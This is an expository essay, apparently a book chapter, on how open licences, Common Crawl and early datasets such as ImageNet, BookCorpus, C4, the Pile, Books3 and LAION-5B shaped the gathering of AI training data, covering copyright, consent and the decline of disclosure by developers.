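Licence conditions bind only people who need copyright permission to use the work. Creative Commons wrote this rule into its licences, and the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License Version 3* (2007) likewise acknowledges fair use rights. A company whose training is fair use in the United States, or falls under the EU's text and data mining exception, can therefore train on an openly licensed work without crediting the author or sharing anything in return.

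In 2019, IBM researchers used more than a million Creative Commons photographs from Flickr in facial recognition research. Spichtinger (2026) notes in ERCIM News that companies relying on fair use could ignore even a non-commercial restriction.

If no exception applies, the conditions still don't all take effect at the same point. In its guidance on AI training, Creative Commons separates what each element legally requires from what a cautious developer would do to follow it:

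| Element | When it takes effect | How to follow it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | When someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation | Link to the source of the dataset, and ideally to the work behind a particular answer |
| ShareAlike | When someone publicly shares an adaptation | Release a public model or output based on the work under the same licence |
| NonCommercial | On any use that needs copyright permission | Avoid commercial gain at every stage |
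| NoDerivatives | When someone publicly shares an adaptation | Leave the work out of the training data |

The right-hand column is based on the strictest reading of the law, and Creative Commons warns that following it will probably mean doing more than the law requires.

A developer may copy a Wikipedia article for training whether or not a copyright exception applies, because the licence grants any permission the law requires. The legal dispute is about what happens afterwards, when the developer publishes the corpus, releases the model or sells its output. A company that keeps its corpus and model on its own servers may never trigger the attribution or share-alike conditions through training. If a work is under a non-commercial licence, however, a commercial developer who needed permission would be in breach from the first copy.

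Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) notes that the law may treat publicly available works differently if a developer got them from a pirated dataset or by bypassing a paywall.

### The case for share-alike in models

Some programmers argue that a model trained on GPL code is based on that code, so anyone who distributes the model must license it under the GPL. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) found no court that had accepted this theory, although some licence claims survived an early ruling in a lawsuit over GitHub's coding assistant Copilot.

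In *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (2024), Szkalej and Senftleben examine the equivalent argument for Creative Commons licences under EU law and think it will usually fail. Share-alike applies to "adapted material", and a model counts as that only if it contains recognisable, protected parts of the original. They describe a trained model as a collection of data points and vectors, which normally doesn't contain such parts. The analysis is different for a model that has memorised a text. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the EU exception covers training but not memorisation, as Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) explains.

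The licence is more likely to apply to published datasets, because they contain the works themselves. Szkalej and Senftleben argue that anyone who offers such a dataset to the public may have to pass on the share-alike terms. If the publisher doesn't, a developer who trains on the dataset may also lose the protection of the EU exceptions, because those require lawful access. This could affect many corpora, since text extraction often removes the licence notices.

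The same paper also describes a way to extend share-alike to models themselves. A rightholder could opt out of the EU's general mining exception and offer developers a new licence that allows training on condition that they share the resulting model. Developers would have to impose the same condition on companies that use the model, and those companies on their users. Because these obligations are contractual, they would apply even if neither the model nor its output contained any protected text.

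This plan would be hard to carry out. It wouldn't bind research organisations, whose exception has no opt-out, or developers in countries where training needs no permission. Wikipedia's copyright belongs to a very large number of contributors, who would have to act together. Share-alike licences can also conflict, since a model couldn't comply with two licences if each required it to be released under that licence alone. The plan also conflicts with a founding principle of Creative Commons, that a licence should never take away freedoms the law already gives.

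The Free Software Foundation has asked for much the same outcome without relying on a new licence. In March 2026 it announced that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about Stallman that the foundation had published under the GNU Free Documentation License. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes the foundation's demand that Anthropic give users the complete model, the training data, the settings and the source code. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes, and the weights alone may not be enough for someone who wants to retrain a model.

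Creative Commons has decided not to add AI conditions to its existing licences. The licences cover only copyright and closely related rights, and their value depends on everyone being able to trust the standard terms. The organisation is developing a separate system, called CC signals, for preferences about AI. *CC License Guidance* still recommends the most flexible licence that suits an author's aims, since stricter terms may also hinder teachers and translators. Creative Commons tells authors that the only way to be certain no AI system uses their work is not to share it. It reports that some members of the movement regard any attempt to control AI uses beyond copyright as a betrayal of open sharing, while others think it is essential.

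## Common Crawl and the first datasets taken from the web, 2007 to 2019

An open licence covers only work whose author chose one, and most web pages have none. Common Crawl has copied billions of them anyway since 2008. University researchers gathered photographs and novels in much the same way, and few asked the creators for permission. The practice drew little public protest until 2019, when photographers who had chosen open licences learned how researchers were using their pictures.

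### An archive for people outside Google

Gil Elbaz joined Google in 2003, when it bought his advertising technology company, Applied Semantics, and left in 2007. He made his remark about a "monopoly of innovation" to the podcast host Alejandro Cremades. He was explaining the origins of Factual, a company he started in 2008 to sell data about places, and didn't mention Common Crawl. Baack (2024) points this out in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a longer version of his study, but argues that the same vision lay behind both Factual and Common Crawl.

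Elbaz gave a more direct reason in *A Free Database of the Entire Web May Spawn the Next Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2013). Around 2008 he had noticed that researchers with new ideas about web data felt compelled to take jobs at Google, the only place where they could test them. Nova Spivack, one of the first board members, was thinking mainly of search engines. In *Announcing Common Crawl*, he said he hoped an open index would let startups compete and stop any one company from monopolising "the index of humanity's knowledge". These accounts cover what entrepreneurs, scientists and students could do with the web's contents, but not what the people who wrote the pages might want.

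The project had close ties to the free-culture movement. Its director from 2011, Lisa Green, came from Creative Commons, and Common Crawl (2011) said Elbaz was driven by a desire for "a truly open web". Spivack said on a talk show that the archive should stay free, "like the public library system". The comparison is slightly too generous, since public libraries normally pay for their books and Common Crawl did not pay for the pages it copied.

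Elbaz provided nearly all of Common Crawl's funding. Dallas Card, who researches language processing, found in its tax filings that Elbaz's family foundation gave about $4 million between 2007 and 2022. Microsoft gave $155,000 in two instalments, and there were no other contributions. Around 2020 the organisation had one employee. Amazon has stored the archive free of charge since 2012 under an open data programme. Before that, people who downloaded the files paid Amazon for the transfer.

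The first public release, in late 2011, held about five billion pages. Common Crawl's *Answers to Recent Community Questions* (2011) estimated that a programmer could process the whole collection on rented computers for about $150. A few companies used it, including Factual and TinEye, which finds copies of an image online. One programmer calculated that 22 percent of pages linked to Facebook, and the project helped him get funding for a startup.

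But researchers made up most of the archive's users for most of its history. The data suited them better than it suited businesses, because people studying language can use year-old pages, while a search engine needs fresh ones. A Common Crawl employee admitted in 2011 that the crawl was unlikely ever to match Google's. In the first language-processing paper using Common Crawl that Card knows of, from 2013, researchers searched the archive for pages that existed in two languages and used them to train translation software. Much of that text seems to have come from hotel booking sites. Card dates the first large language model trained on Common Crawl to 2019, when a group at the University of Washington built Grover to write and detect fake news. A year later, OpenAI took most of GPT-3's training text from the archive.

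### An early question about copyright

Programmers asked about copyright within a day or so of the 2011 release. In pooyak's thread on the forum Hacker News, *Free 5 Billion Page Web Index Now Available from Common Crawl Foundation* (2011), a reader who used Creative Commons licences on all their own sites asked whether website owners could complain that the foundation was distributing their work without permission. Another warned that people would republish stolen articles with advertisements around them. A Common Crawl employee replied that the crawler obeyed robots.txt, and pointed to terms of use that prohibited users from violating other people's rights.

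This reply didn't explain what gave Common Crawl the right to copy and distribute the pages. Robots.txt deals with fetching, and the terms of use passed responsibility for everything else to the users. An early Common Crawl FAQ even required users to respect the terms of every site in the archive. Nobody could have read the terms of the sites behind five billion pages, so in practice the rule protected the foundation more than it protected authors.

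The foundation justified its approach as fair use, and by 2017 it was recommending that approach to other web archives. In a message to internet researchers, *experiences making large web archives datasets accessible for research?*, Leetaru (2017) cautioned that the meaning of fair use was "highly contested" and that some countries had no equivalent. Publishers have since rejected the foundation's position, and in June 2026 a trade group demanded that the foundation stop copying their work and remove what it already had, as Southern (2026) reports in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*.

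### How the crawler chooses pages

In 2011 Common Crawl knew of 15 billion web addresses and downloaded the five billion it considered most important. Between 2013 and 2016 it relied mainly on lists of addresses donated by other organisations, above all the search startup blekko. When the donations dwindled, the crawl engineer introduced a score called harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl has used in selecting addresses since 2017.

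The score measures how easily someone can reach a domain by following links. For a domain *x*, it is the sum of 1/*d*(*y*, *x*) over every other domain *y*, where *d*(*y*, *x*) is the fewest links needed to get from *y* to *x*. A domain with no route to *x* adds nothing. Suppose three sites link to the radio hobbyist's site and 20 others link to one of those three. The three add 1 each and the 20 add a half each, for a score of 13. If an encyclopedia with links from 1,000 other sites then links to the hobbyist, and none of these sites had a route to the hobbyist before, the score rises by 501.

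Google's PageRank, the best-known score of this kind, gives more weight to links from important pages, while harmonic centrality treats all domains alike and counts only the distance between them. The engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality was better at avoiding spam.

Each address starts with the score of its domain. The software then raises the priority of pages it has never fetched, or hasn't fetched for a long time, and lowers that of pages it fetched recently. It moves the cut-off up or down until the selection fills the monthly quota. Crawls still overlap a good deal. Common Crawl reported that about 56 percent of the 2.94 billion addresses in its April 2017 crawl had also been in the March crawl, and that 550 million were new to the archive. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 767.9 million of 2.2 billion addresses were new.

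These rules produce a large but unrepresentative collection. A representative sample would give every page a known chance of selection, but nobody knows how many pages there are on the web, which the director called "practically infinite". Sites such as Wikipedia always score high enough to get in, while a site that few others link to may appear one month and be missing the next. The crawler runs on servers in the United States, so multilingual websites often send it their English version. Facebook and other social networks blocked it long before the dispute over AI. Robots.txt probably added another bias, because big platforms had staff who knew how to keep a crawler out and many bloggers didn't know the file existed.

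Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in the archive because someone may want to measure how common it is. In 2011 it gave a similar reason for keeping spam, saying that people need it to build spam filters. Staff now try to avoid spam, partly because networks of junk pages that link to each other can trap the crawler.

Much of what outsiders know about these choices comes from Baack, who interviewed the director and the crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each in mid-2023, when the foundation had three employees. He also went through 376 mailing-list threads from 2020 to 2023, searched older ones by keyword, and analysed eight threads closely along with the website, the engineer's slides and published interviews with Elbaz and two former directors. The engineer had worked on the crawler since 2016, so the study is most reliable on how the crawler has operated since then. It is weaker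 on the early years because Baack didn't interview Elbaz and the director had been in the job for only a few months.

Baack checked the papers on 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true number may be higher, because some developers disclosed too little for him to tell whether they had used it. He did not interview the people who build language models.

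The director told Baack that Common Crawl would challenge any rule that let people but not machines read a web page. The director wanted to deal with unwanted effects "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". This defence is persuasive for a program that counts words on a page, but less so for the archive itself, because a person who reads a blog post doesn't normally give copies to thousands of strangers.

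### ImageNet and BookCorpus

Computer vision researchers had started collecting images from the web at about the same time. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, wanted to give software many examples of every kind of object. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how her team took nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and typed them into several image search engines. To find more pictures, they added words from broader categories and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then checked whether each picture matched its category. The first version had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and the collection eventually passed 14 million images, many of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

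The ImageNet team paid the workers who labelled the photographs but didn't ask the photographers for permission. The project said on its website that it didn't own the copyright in the images, and compared its lists of links and thumbnails to an image search engine. This was close to the use that the Ninth Circuit had approved in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*. But the project also gave full-size images to researchers who promised to use them only for non-commercial research or education, whereas Arriba had deleted its full-size copies.

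Research and business proved hard to keep separate. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and won the project's annual contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Google bought their company a few months later. The promise applied to the images, but most of the commercial value lay in the researchers and their methods.

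In 2015 Zhu, Kiros and colleagues at Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built BookCorpus to train software that would match scenes in films with passages in the novels they were based on. They needed a lot of prose, so they copied 11,038 free books of more than 20,000 words each from Smashwords, where authors publish and sell their own ebooks. Of these books, 2,865 were romances. Their paper, *Aligning Books and Movies*, called the writers "yet unpublished authors", although the writers had published the books themselves.

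Google then used BookCorpus to make its software's sentences more natural. Lea (2016) told some of the novelists about this while reporting *Google Swallows 11,000 Novels to Improve AI's Conversation* for *The Guardian*. Google said the research was fair use because it did not harm the novelists and had a very different purpose from theirs. The Authors Guild, which had lost its case over Google's book scanning the year before, objected that a very rich company was making commercial use of the novelists' writing. The story soon faded, and in 2018 OpenAI used BookCorpus to train its first GPT model and Google used it to train BERT, a widely used language model.

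Bandy and Vincent (2021) published the first thorough check of the books, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. They found only 7,185 different books among the 11,038 files. Hundreds contained a notice asking readers who hadn't bought the book to get their own copy from Smashwords, but the researchers who had collected the books treated a price of zero as permission to copy. Many authors give away a first novel for a while to attract readers to the next one. About 400 of the books were no longer free by the time of the check, and one copy of each would have cost roughly $1,200 in total.

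### Why researchers stopped asking

As face recognition datasets grew, their makers gradually stopped asking for consent. Early researchers had to ask because they took the photographs themselves. In the 1990s, a US military programme called FERET photographed 1,199 people in organised sessions, which was slow and expensive. In 2007, a group at the University of Massachusetts released Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people taken from online news. The group didn't need to arrange photo sessions, and the varied lighting and poses made the dataset a better test of real conditions. In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed more than 100 face datasets made between 1976 and 2019, which contained 145 million images of over 17 million people.

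Several sociological studies try to explain this change. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) examined the papers and talks in which ImageNet's creators presented their work. It found a belief in accumulating ever more data, an assumption that software could determine what a picture means, and a tendency to obscure the workers who labelled the images. The belief in accumulating data helps to explain the missing permissions, since a researcher who thinks of online photographs as a natural resource has no obvious reason to look for the photographer.

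For *The Social Construction of Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2023) interviewed dataset builders, who described practical problems: pressure to collect more, limited money, a reliance on shortcuts, and uncertainty about who was accountable for the result. Each of these makes a ready-made source attractive. Asking a million photographers for permission would take longer than most research grants last, and a team that left out everyone who didn't reply would have a smaller dataset than its rivals. The uncertainty about accountability also let each group rely on the one before it. ImageNet's terms made users responsible for what they did with the images, as Common Crawl's did for web pages.

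Professional rewards had the same effect. Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, analysed the documentation of computer vision datasets and concluded that the field valued "efficiency over care" and work on models over work on data. Once many papers had reported results on ImageNet, newcomers had to use it too if they wanted their results to be comparable.

These studies rely on published texts and people's memories, so they can't show how often a team considered asking permission and decided against it. Their findings do fit the sequence of events, in which researchers could access the material, their colleagues used it without trouble, and almost nobody complained for years.

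### The Flickr faces

YFCC100M seemed to avoid the problem. Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released it in 2014 as a list of 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos that their owners had put under Creative Commons licences. About 31.8 million of the items allowed commercial use (Thomee, Shamma and colleagues, 2016, *YFCC100M*). The main file gave links and descriptions instead of the pictures, so owners could in principle withdraw a photograph from later research by deleting it.

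Many of the photographs showed people. In *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2016) at the University of Washington used a million of them to test whether software could pick out one person among hundreds of thousands of strangers. The university later released a training set with 4.7 million photographs of about 672,000 people. It distributed the pictures themselves, so deleting one from Flickr did not remove it from the training set. Google, Tencent and the Chinese surveillance company SenseTime were among the users.

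In January 2019 IBM announced Diversity in Faces, which annotated about a million YFCC100M photographs with measurements such as skin colour, facial symmetry and the distances between features. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) had shown that IBM's software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in 34.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent for lighter-skinned men. IBM hoped that more varied data would help researchers correct such errors.

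Six weeks later, in the NBC News article *Facial Recognition's "Dirty Little Secret"*, Solon (2019) told photographers that their pictures were in the dataset. Greg Peverill-Conti, a public relations executive in Boston, had more than 700 photographs in it and said that none of the people in them knew. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but it asked photographers to send links to the ones they wanted removed and hadn't published a list of what the dataset contained. It also couldn't delete copies that other researchers had already downloaded.

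The photographers had given permission through a standard licence they chose themselves, but many still felt wronged. Earlier complaints about web datasets had concerned copying without permission, so this was the first clear case in AI research where following the customs of free culture didn't prevent the grievance. The non-commercial condition on some photographs raised a separate legal doubt, but people were most upset about how their pictures were used. They had expected their holiday and party pictures to illustrate a blog or a school project, and hadn't imagined that a machine would measure their friends' faces.

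Ryan Merkley, then chief executive of Creative Commons, answered the next day in *Use and Fair Use* (2019). He wrote that the licences were designed to loosen restrictive copyright. He argued that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" or to regulate surveillance, and that both were matters for public policy.

Merkley was right about the law. The copyright in a snapshot normally belongs to whoever took it, so a stricter licence would have strengthened the photographer's position without protecting the person in the picture. Creative Commons had faced this problem in 2007, when Virgin Mobile Australia advertised with a photograph of a Texas teenager that her church youth counsellor had posted on Flickr under an attribution licence. Her family sued, and at first named Creative Commons as a defendant too.

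Still, his answer gave the photographers little to act on. Creative Commons had spent 17 years teaching people to state their wishes about reuse through a licence, but no licence could express the wish many of them now had. Some of the people in the pictures had never agreed to anything, and some were children. In *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, Hill and Krolik (2019) traced two of the children for *The New York Times* through photographs their mother had uploaded in the mid-2000s and largely forgotten. The family had lived in Illinois, where a 2008 law requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. Illinois residents relied on that law, not copyright, when they sued IBM over Diversity in Faces in 2020.

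## The text and image corpora of large models, 2019 to 2023

From 2019 onwards, developers of large models built corpora from millions of sites. Most of these sites carried no licence, whereas the Flickr photographers had at least chosen one. The developers published detailed accounts of the early corpora, so outsiders can see which open-web customs each corpus relied on.

### WebText and C4

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Most earlier language models had learned from a single kind of writing, such as news or novels, but the GPT-2 team wanted text that contained examples of many tasks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, lists web pages on which someone quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English,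 which gives a model some practice in translation. The team preferred web text to dialogue because the text was "passively available" without anyone having to talk to the model.

The team's first experiments with Common Crawl, an obvious source, turned up too much unintelligible text, so they used Reddit to find better pages. Their program followed every outside link that had earned at least three karma, the points Reddit users give each other by voting. They took three karma as a sign that other people had found the page interesting, educational or funny. The resulting dataset, WebText, came from 45 million links and held slightly over eight million documents after cleaning.

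Reddit users had therefore done the quality control for free and without knowing it, by voting to help each other find things to read. The people who wrote the linked pages may never have used Reddit. OpenAI did not publish WebText. On GitHub, it gave an email address for anyone who believed their work was in the dataset and wanted it removed, but without a public copy, most authors could only guess whether their work was included.

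OpenAI also held back the full model at first because it feared misuse. But *OpenGPT-2* describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling soon reproduced many of the results. Other developers adopted OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's dataset.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how Google researchers made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl with simple rules. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They dropped every page with fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or any word on a public list of obscene terms. They also removed repeated passages and pages that a program didn't confidently identify as English. These rules would probably have kept the paragraphs of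 a radio hobbyist's post but removed its table of part numbers.

A corpus made only of Creative Commons pages already existed, but Google's researchers gave its narrower scope as one reason to build a new dataset. They treated open licensing as a limit on how much text they could collect rather than as a permission they needed.

Two years later, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what C4 contained. Google's patent search supplied more text than any other website, and some of its patents were machine translations. Just over half of the sampled pages came from servers in the United States. India, with its tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as the US. Many sites rent server space abroad, so server location is only a rough guide to where authors live, but foreign hosting is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

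Dodge and colleagues also looked at what the list of obscene words had removed. The list was originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in white-aligned English. The researchers identified dialects with a model trained on tweets, so individual labels may be wrong, but the difference is large.

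The rule also removed a disproportionate share of long documents. By their totals, it removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8 percent, but 21 percent of the tokens. The rule excluded whole pages, and long documents are more likely than short ones to contain any given word.

### What GPT-3 read

For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI combined filtered Common Crawl pages with an enlarged WebText, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. It took the pages from 41 monthly Common Crawl releases and filtered them by how closely they resembled text it considered good. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains that OpenAI enlarged WebText by adding links posted on Reddit in the first ten months of 2018.

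*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports each source's size, its share of the training text, and how many times the model went through it. The third column below is calculated from the reported sizes.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available tokens | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
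| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The sources add up to 499 billion tokens, but GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion. Common Crawl's 60 percent share of that is 180 billion tokens, or 44 percent of the 410 billion available, so OpenAI left more than half of the Common Crawl text it had prepared unused. Wikipedia's 3 percent is nine billion tokens, or about three passes through three billion, which matches the published 3.4 within rounding. One of the published numbers for WebText2 is probably wrong, since 22 percent of 300 billion is 66 billion tokens, which is 3.5 passes rather than the published 2.9.

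People quote two percentages for Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's data because they measure different things. Baack's figure of more than 80 percent is the archive's share of the tokens OpenAI collected, so it is better for judging how much OpenAI relied on Common Crawl as a supplier. The 60 percent figure is the archive's share of the text the model learned from, so it is better for judging how much Common Crawl's pages could have influenced the model.

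GPT-3 was trained on the average Wikipedia token nearly eight times as often as on the average Common Crawl token. Brown and colleagues sampled more often from sources they considered better, accepting a little overfitting (learning the training text too closely) in exchange for better data. Volunteers wrote and edited the Wikipedia articles, and Reddit users picked the pages in WebText2. Together these two sources made up about 4 percent of the available tokens but 25 percent of the tokens used in training.

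Other developers treated Wikipedia in much the same way. Microsoft and Nvidia trained their model on it 3.2 times over, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). DeepMind tested seven mixtures for its Gopher model, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), but had fixed Wikipedia's share beforehand so that the model would train on all of it. The mixture weights therefore reflect what developers believed about volunteer-edited text, not how much it improved the models. Wikipedia's share has since shrunk, mainly because the rest of the data grew. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up only 0.04 percent of *Olmo 3*'s main corpus, but that is still about 2.4 billion tokens.

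OpenAI's account of GPT-3's training data was relatively open, but it didn't identify the books in Books1 and Books2, two collections it called "internet-based" that supplied about a sixth of the training mix. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that both are much larger than BookCorpus and that OpenAI never released them.

### The Pile and Books3

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, wanted to give everyone a corpus for training models like GPT-3. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources. The researchers expected a model to learn more from a varied collection than from web pages alone, and found that their own selection from Common Crawl had little on programming, physics, logic or law.

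"The Pile: An 800GB Dataset of Diverse Text for Language Modeling" compares three models of the same size, trained on 40 gigabytes each from the Pile, a filtered version of Common Crawl and unfiltered Common Crawl. One measure was how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of new text, where a lower number means better prediction. On program code, the Pile model needed 0.56 bits, against 1.65 for filtered Common Crawl and 0.93 for unfiltered. The Pile model had an advantage in this test because the test text came from the same sources as its training text. On a separate test of predicting the last word of a passage, the Pile model scored 50.1 percent and the filtered Common Crawl model 49.7 percent.

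Many of the Pile's sources were easy to get because somebody had deliberately made them public. Since 2008, the US National Institutes of Health had required researchers it funded to deposit their articles in PubMed Central. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, offered a file of all its users' contributions. Courts and the patent office published documents in the public domain. EleutherAI could download these sources as prepared collections instead of crawling them page by page.

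Gao and colleagues were unusually frank about permission. They asked three questions about each source: whether the data was publicly available, whether they had obtained and used it in line with the host's terms of service, and whether the authors had consented. They counted unclear consent as no consent. All 22 sources passed the first test, but they differed on the other two:

| Source | Share of the Pile | Follows the host's terms | Authors' consent |
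|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 18.1% | Yes | No |
| PubMed Central | 14.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Books3 | 12.1% | No | No |
| arXiv papers | 9.0% | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub code | 7.6% | Yes | No |
| Stack Exchange | 5.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Wikipedia | 1.5% | Yes | Yes |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.6% | No | No |

EleutherAI marked 12 of the Pile's 22 sources as having authors' consent. Those sources make up 46 percent of the corpus, so by its own count more than half of the Pile lacked consent. The 46 percent is generous, because the definition of consent included cases where a reasonable author should have expected uses "such as research". Someone who answers gardening questions on Stack Exchange may accept a linguist studying the answers without expecting a company to use them for a commercial chatbot.

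Books3 was the most contentious source. The programmer Shawn Presser had released it in 2020 as a copy of Bibliotik, a private site whose members swapped pirated ebooks. Books3 held about 200,000 books, most published in the previous 20 years, according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023). Gao and colleagues wanted books because they help a model follow long texts and tell coherent stories. Their definition of public data excluded material that people could get only with difficulty, such as through a torrent, but they marked Books3 as public, presumably because Presser had made it an ordinary download.

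They defended such sources by arguing that other people had already spread them so widely that one more copy would do little harm. Each group that copies a dataset can make this argument, and each new copy makes the argument easier for the next group to make. They also argued that their non-profit use was fair under US law almost by definition, which overstates the rule. A non-commercial purpose helps, but judges still weigh the other three fair-use factors.

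Companies soon trained models on Books3 too, although a volunteer project's argument for non-profit use does not apply to them. Books3 made up 14.3 percent of the training mixture for Microsoft and Nvidia's model. Meta trained the first version of LLaMA on it, and the financial data company Bloomberg used it for BloombergGPT.

### LAION-5B

Image generators need pictures with descriptions, and another group of volunteers, the German nonprofit LAION, found billions of these in Common Crawl. It relied on alt text, the short description a web author can attach to an image for blind readers who use screen-reading software. Search engines also use alt text to index pictures. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains how LAION turned these descriptions into a dataset.

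To build LAION-5B, the LAION team searched Common Crawl's files for image links with alt text, downloaded the images, and used CLIP, a model OpenAI had released, to check whether each description matched its picture. CLIP represents the image and the text as lists of numbers, or vectors, **u** and **v**. The team scored each match by the cosine of the angle between them, (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|), which is higher when the vectors point in similar directions. They kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion.

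LAION published the links, descriptions and various scores, but not the pictures, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the pictures again, which ten computers could do in about a week. As with YFCC100M, photographers could keep a picture from later users by taking it off the web. LAION released its own data under a Creative Commons licence and stated that it didn't own the copyright in the images or texts.

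LAION stretched open-web customs a long way, as its documentation shows. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that they had assumed anything on open parts of the internet "was intended to be shared freely". Asked whether people had consented, they replied that they followed each site's robots.txt file, and "thus users consent to their sites being crawled". They admitted that people in the photographs might not have agreed to the upload.

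This treats not blocking crawlers as consent, but the person who took a picture often wasn't the one who could block them. The operator of a website controls robots.txt, and the photographer may only have an account there. A page can also display a picture from a different server with its own robots.txt, which Common Crawl doesn't need to read to fetch the page. The file also covers only crawling, not training. The University of Washington's research ethics office told the team that the project didn't need review, because the data was public and the researchers had no contact with the people depicted.

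LAION advised people to use LAION-5B only for academic research, not to build products. Stability AI, which had helped pay for the work, released the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on parts of LAION-5B, before the paper describing the dataset appeared.

### What openness gave in return

The open corpora allowed people outside the largest companies to build models. On a standard test of image recognition, one of OpenAI's largest CLIP models scored 75.6 percent, and a model of the same design trained on LAION's English image-text pairs scored 75.2 percent. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its Falcon models mainly on a new selection of text from Common Crawl, described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).

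Openness also let people find faults in the datasets. Google had released the scripts for making C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues put a finished copy online, with a search tool, so others could check their work. After Abeba Birhane and two colleagues found pornographic and misogynistic material in an earlier LAION dataset, LAION improved its labels for such content. It also ran a website where people could search for their own pictures. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

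Nobody outside OpenAI could run a similar check on the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP. This put open projects at a disadvantage, because critics could examine only public datasets. However, people whose work was used also had a reason to prefer open corpora, even when they objected to the collection, because they could find out what those corpora contained.

### The end of disclosure

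The leading companies disclosed less with each generation. OpenAI described WebText in a few paragraphs, and for GPT-3 it published a table that included two unidentified book collections. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, it gave no details of the training data, citing competition and safety. Meta listed the sources of the first LLaMA in February 2023, but for Llama 2 that July it said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Lawsuits had given companies another motive for silence, because authors suing Meta could point to its mention of Books3. The companies didn't give this as their reason, so its importance can only be inferred.

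Researchers have looked for traces of the data in the parts of a model that companies do publish, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the symbols that most often occur together in a sample of text, so the order of the joins preserves some information about the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate that GPT-2's sample was 99.1 percent English, which fits what OpenAI had said about WebText. It estimates that GPT-3.5's sample was 62.6 percent program code and 3.2 percent non-English text, and that GPT-4o's was 39 percent non-English text. These figures describe only the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the training corpus. An author also can't use them to determine whether a company used a particular page.

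In 2025 and 2026, detailed accounts of training data such as *Olmo 3* and *CuraWeb* were the exception. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, and training data was among the areas developers kept most secret. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary doesn't let outsiders search the corpus.

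### How far the customs caused the outcome

The evidence supports a narrower claim than "open-web norms made large models possible", because "open-web norms" covers several things: a shared archive, open licences, and the custom that anyone may fetch a public page unless its owner objects.

Large companies could have managed without Common Crawl. OpenAI gathered WebText's pages itself. DeepMind drew half of Gopher's training mixture from web pages its own team had collected, and only a tenth from C4. Google had a private set of 6.6 billion image-text pairs, larger than LAION-5B. Baack notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI run their own crawlers.

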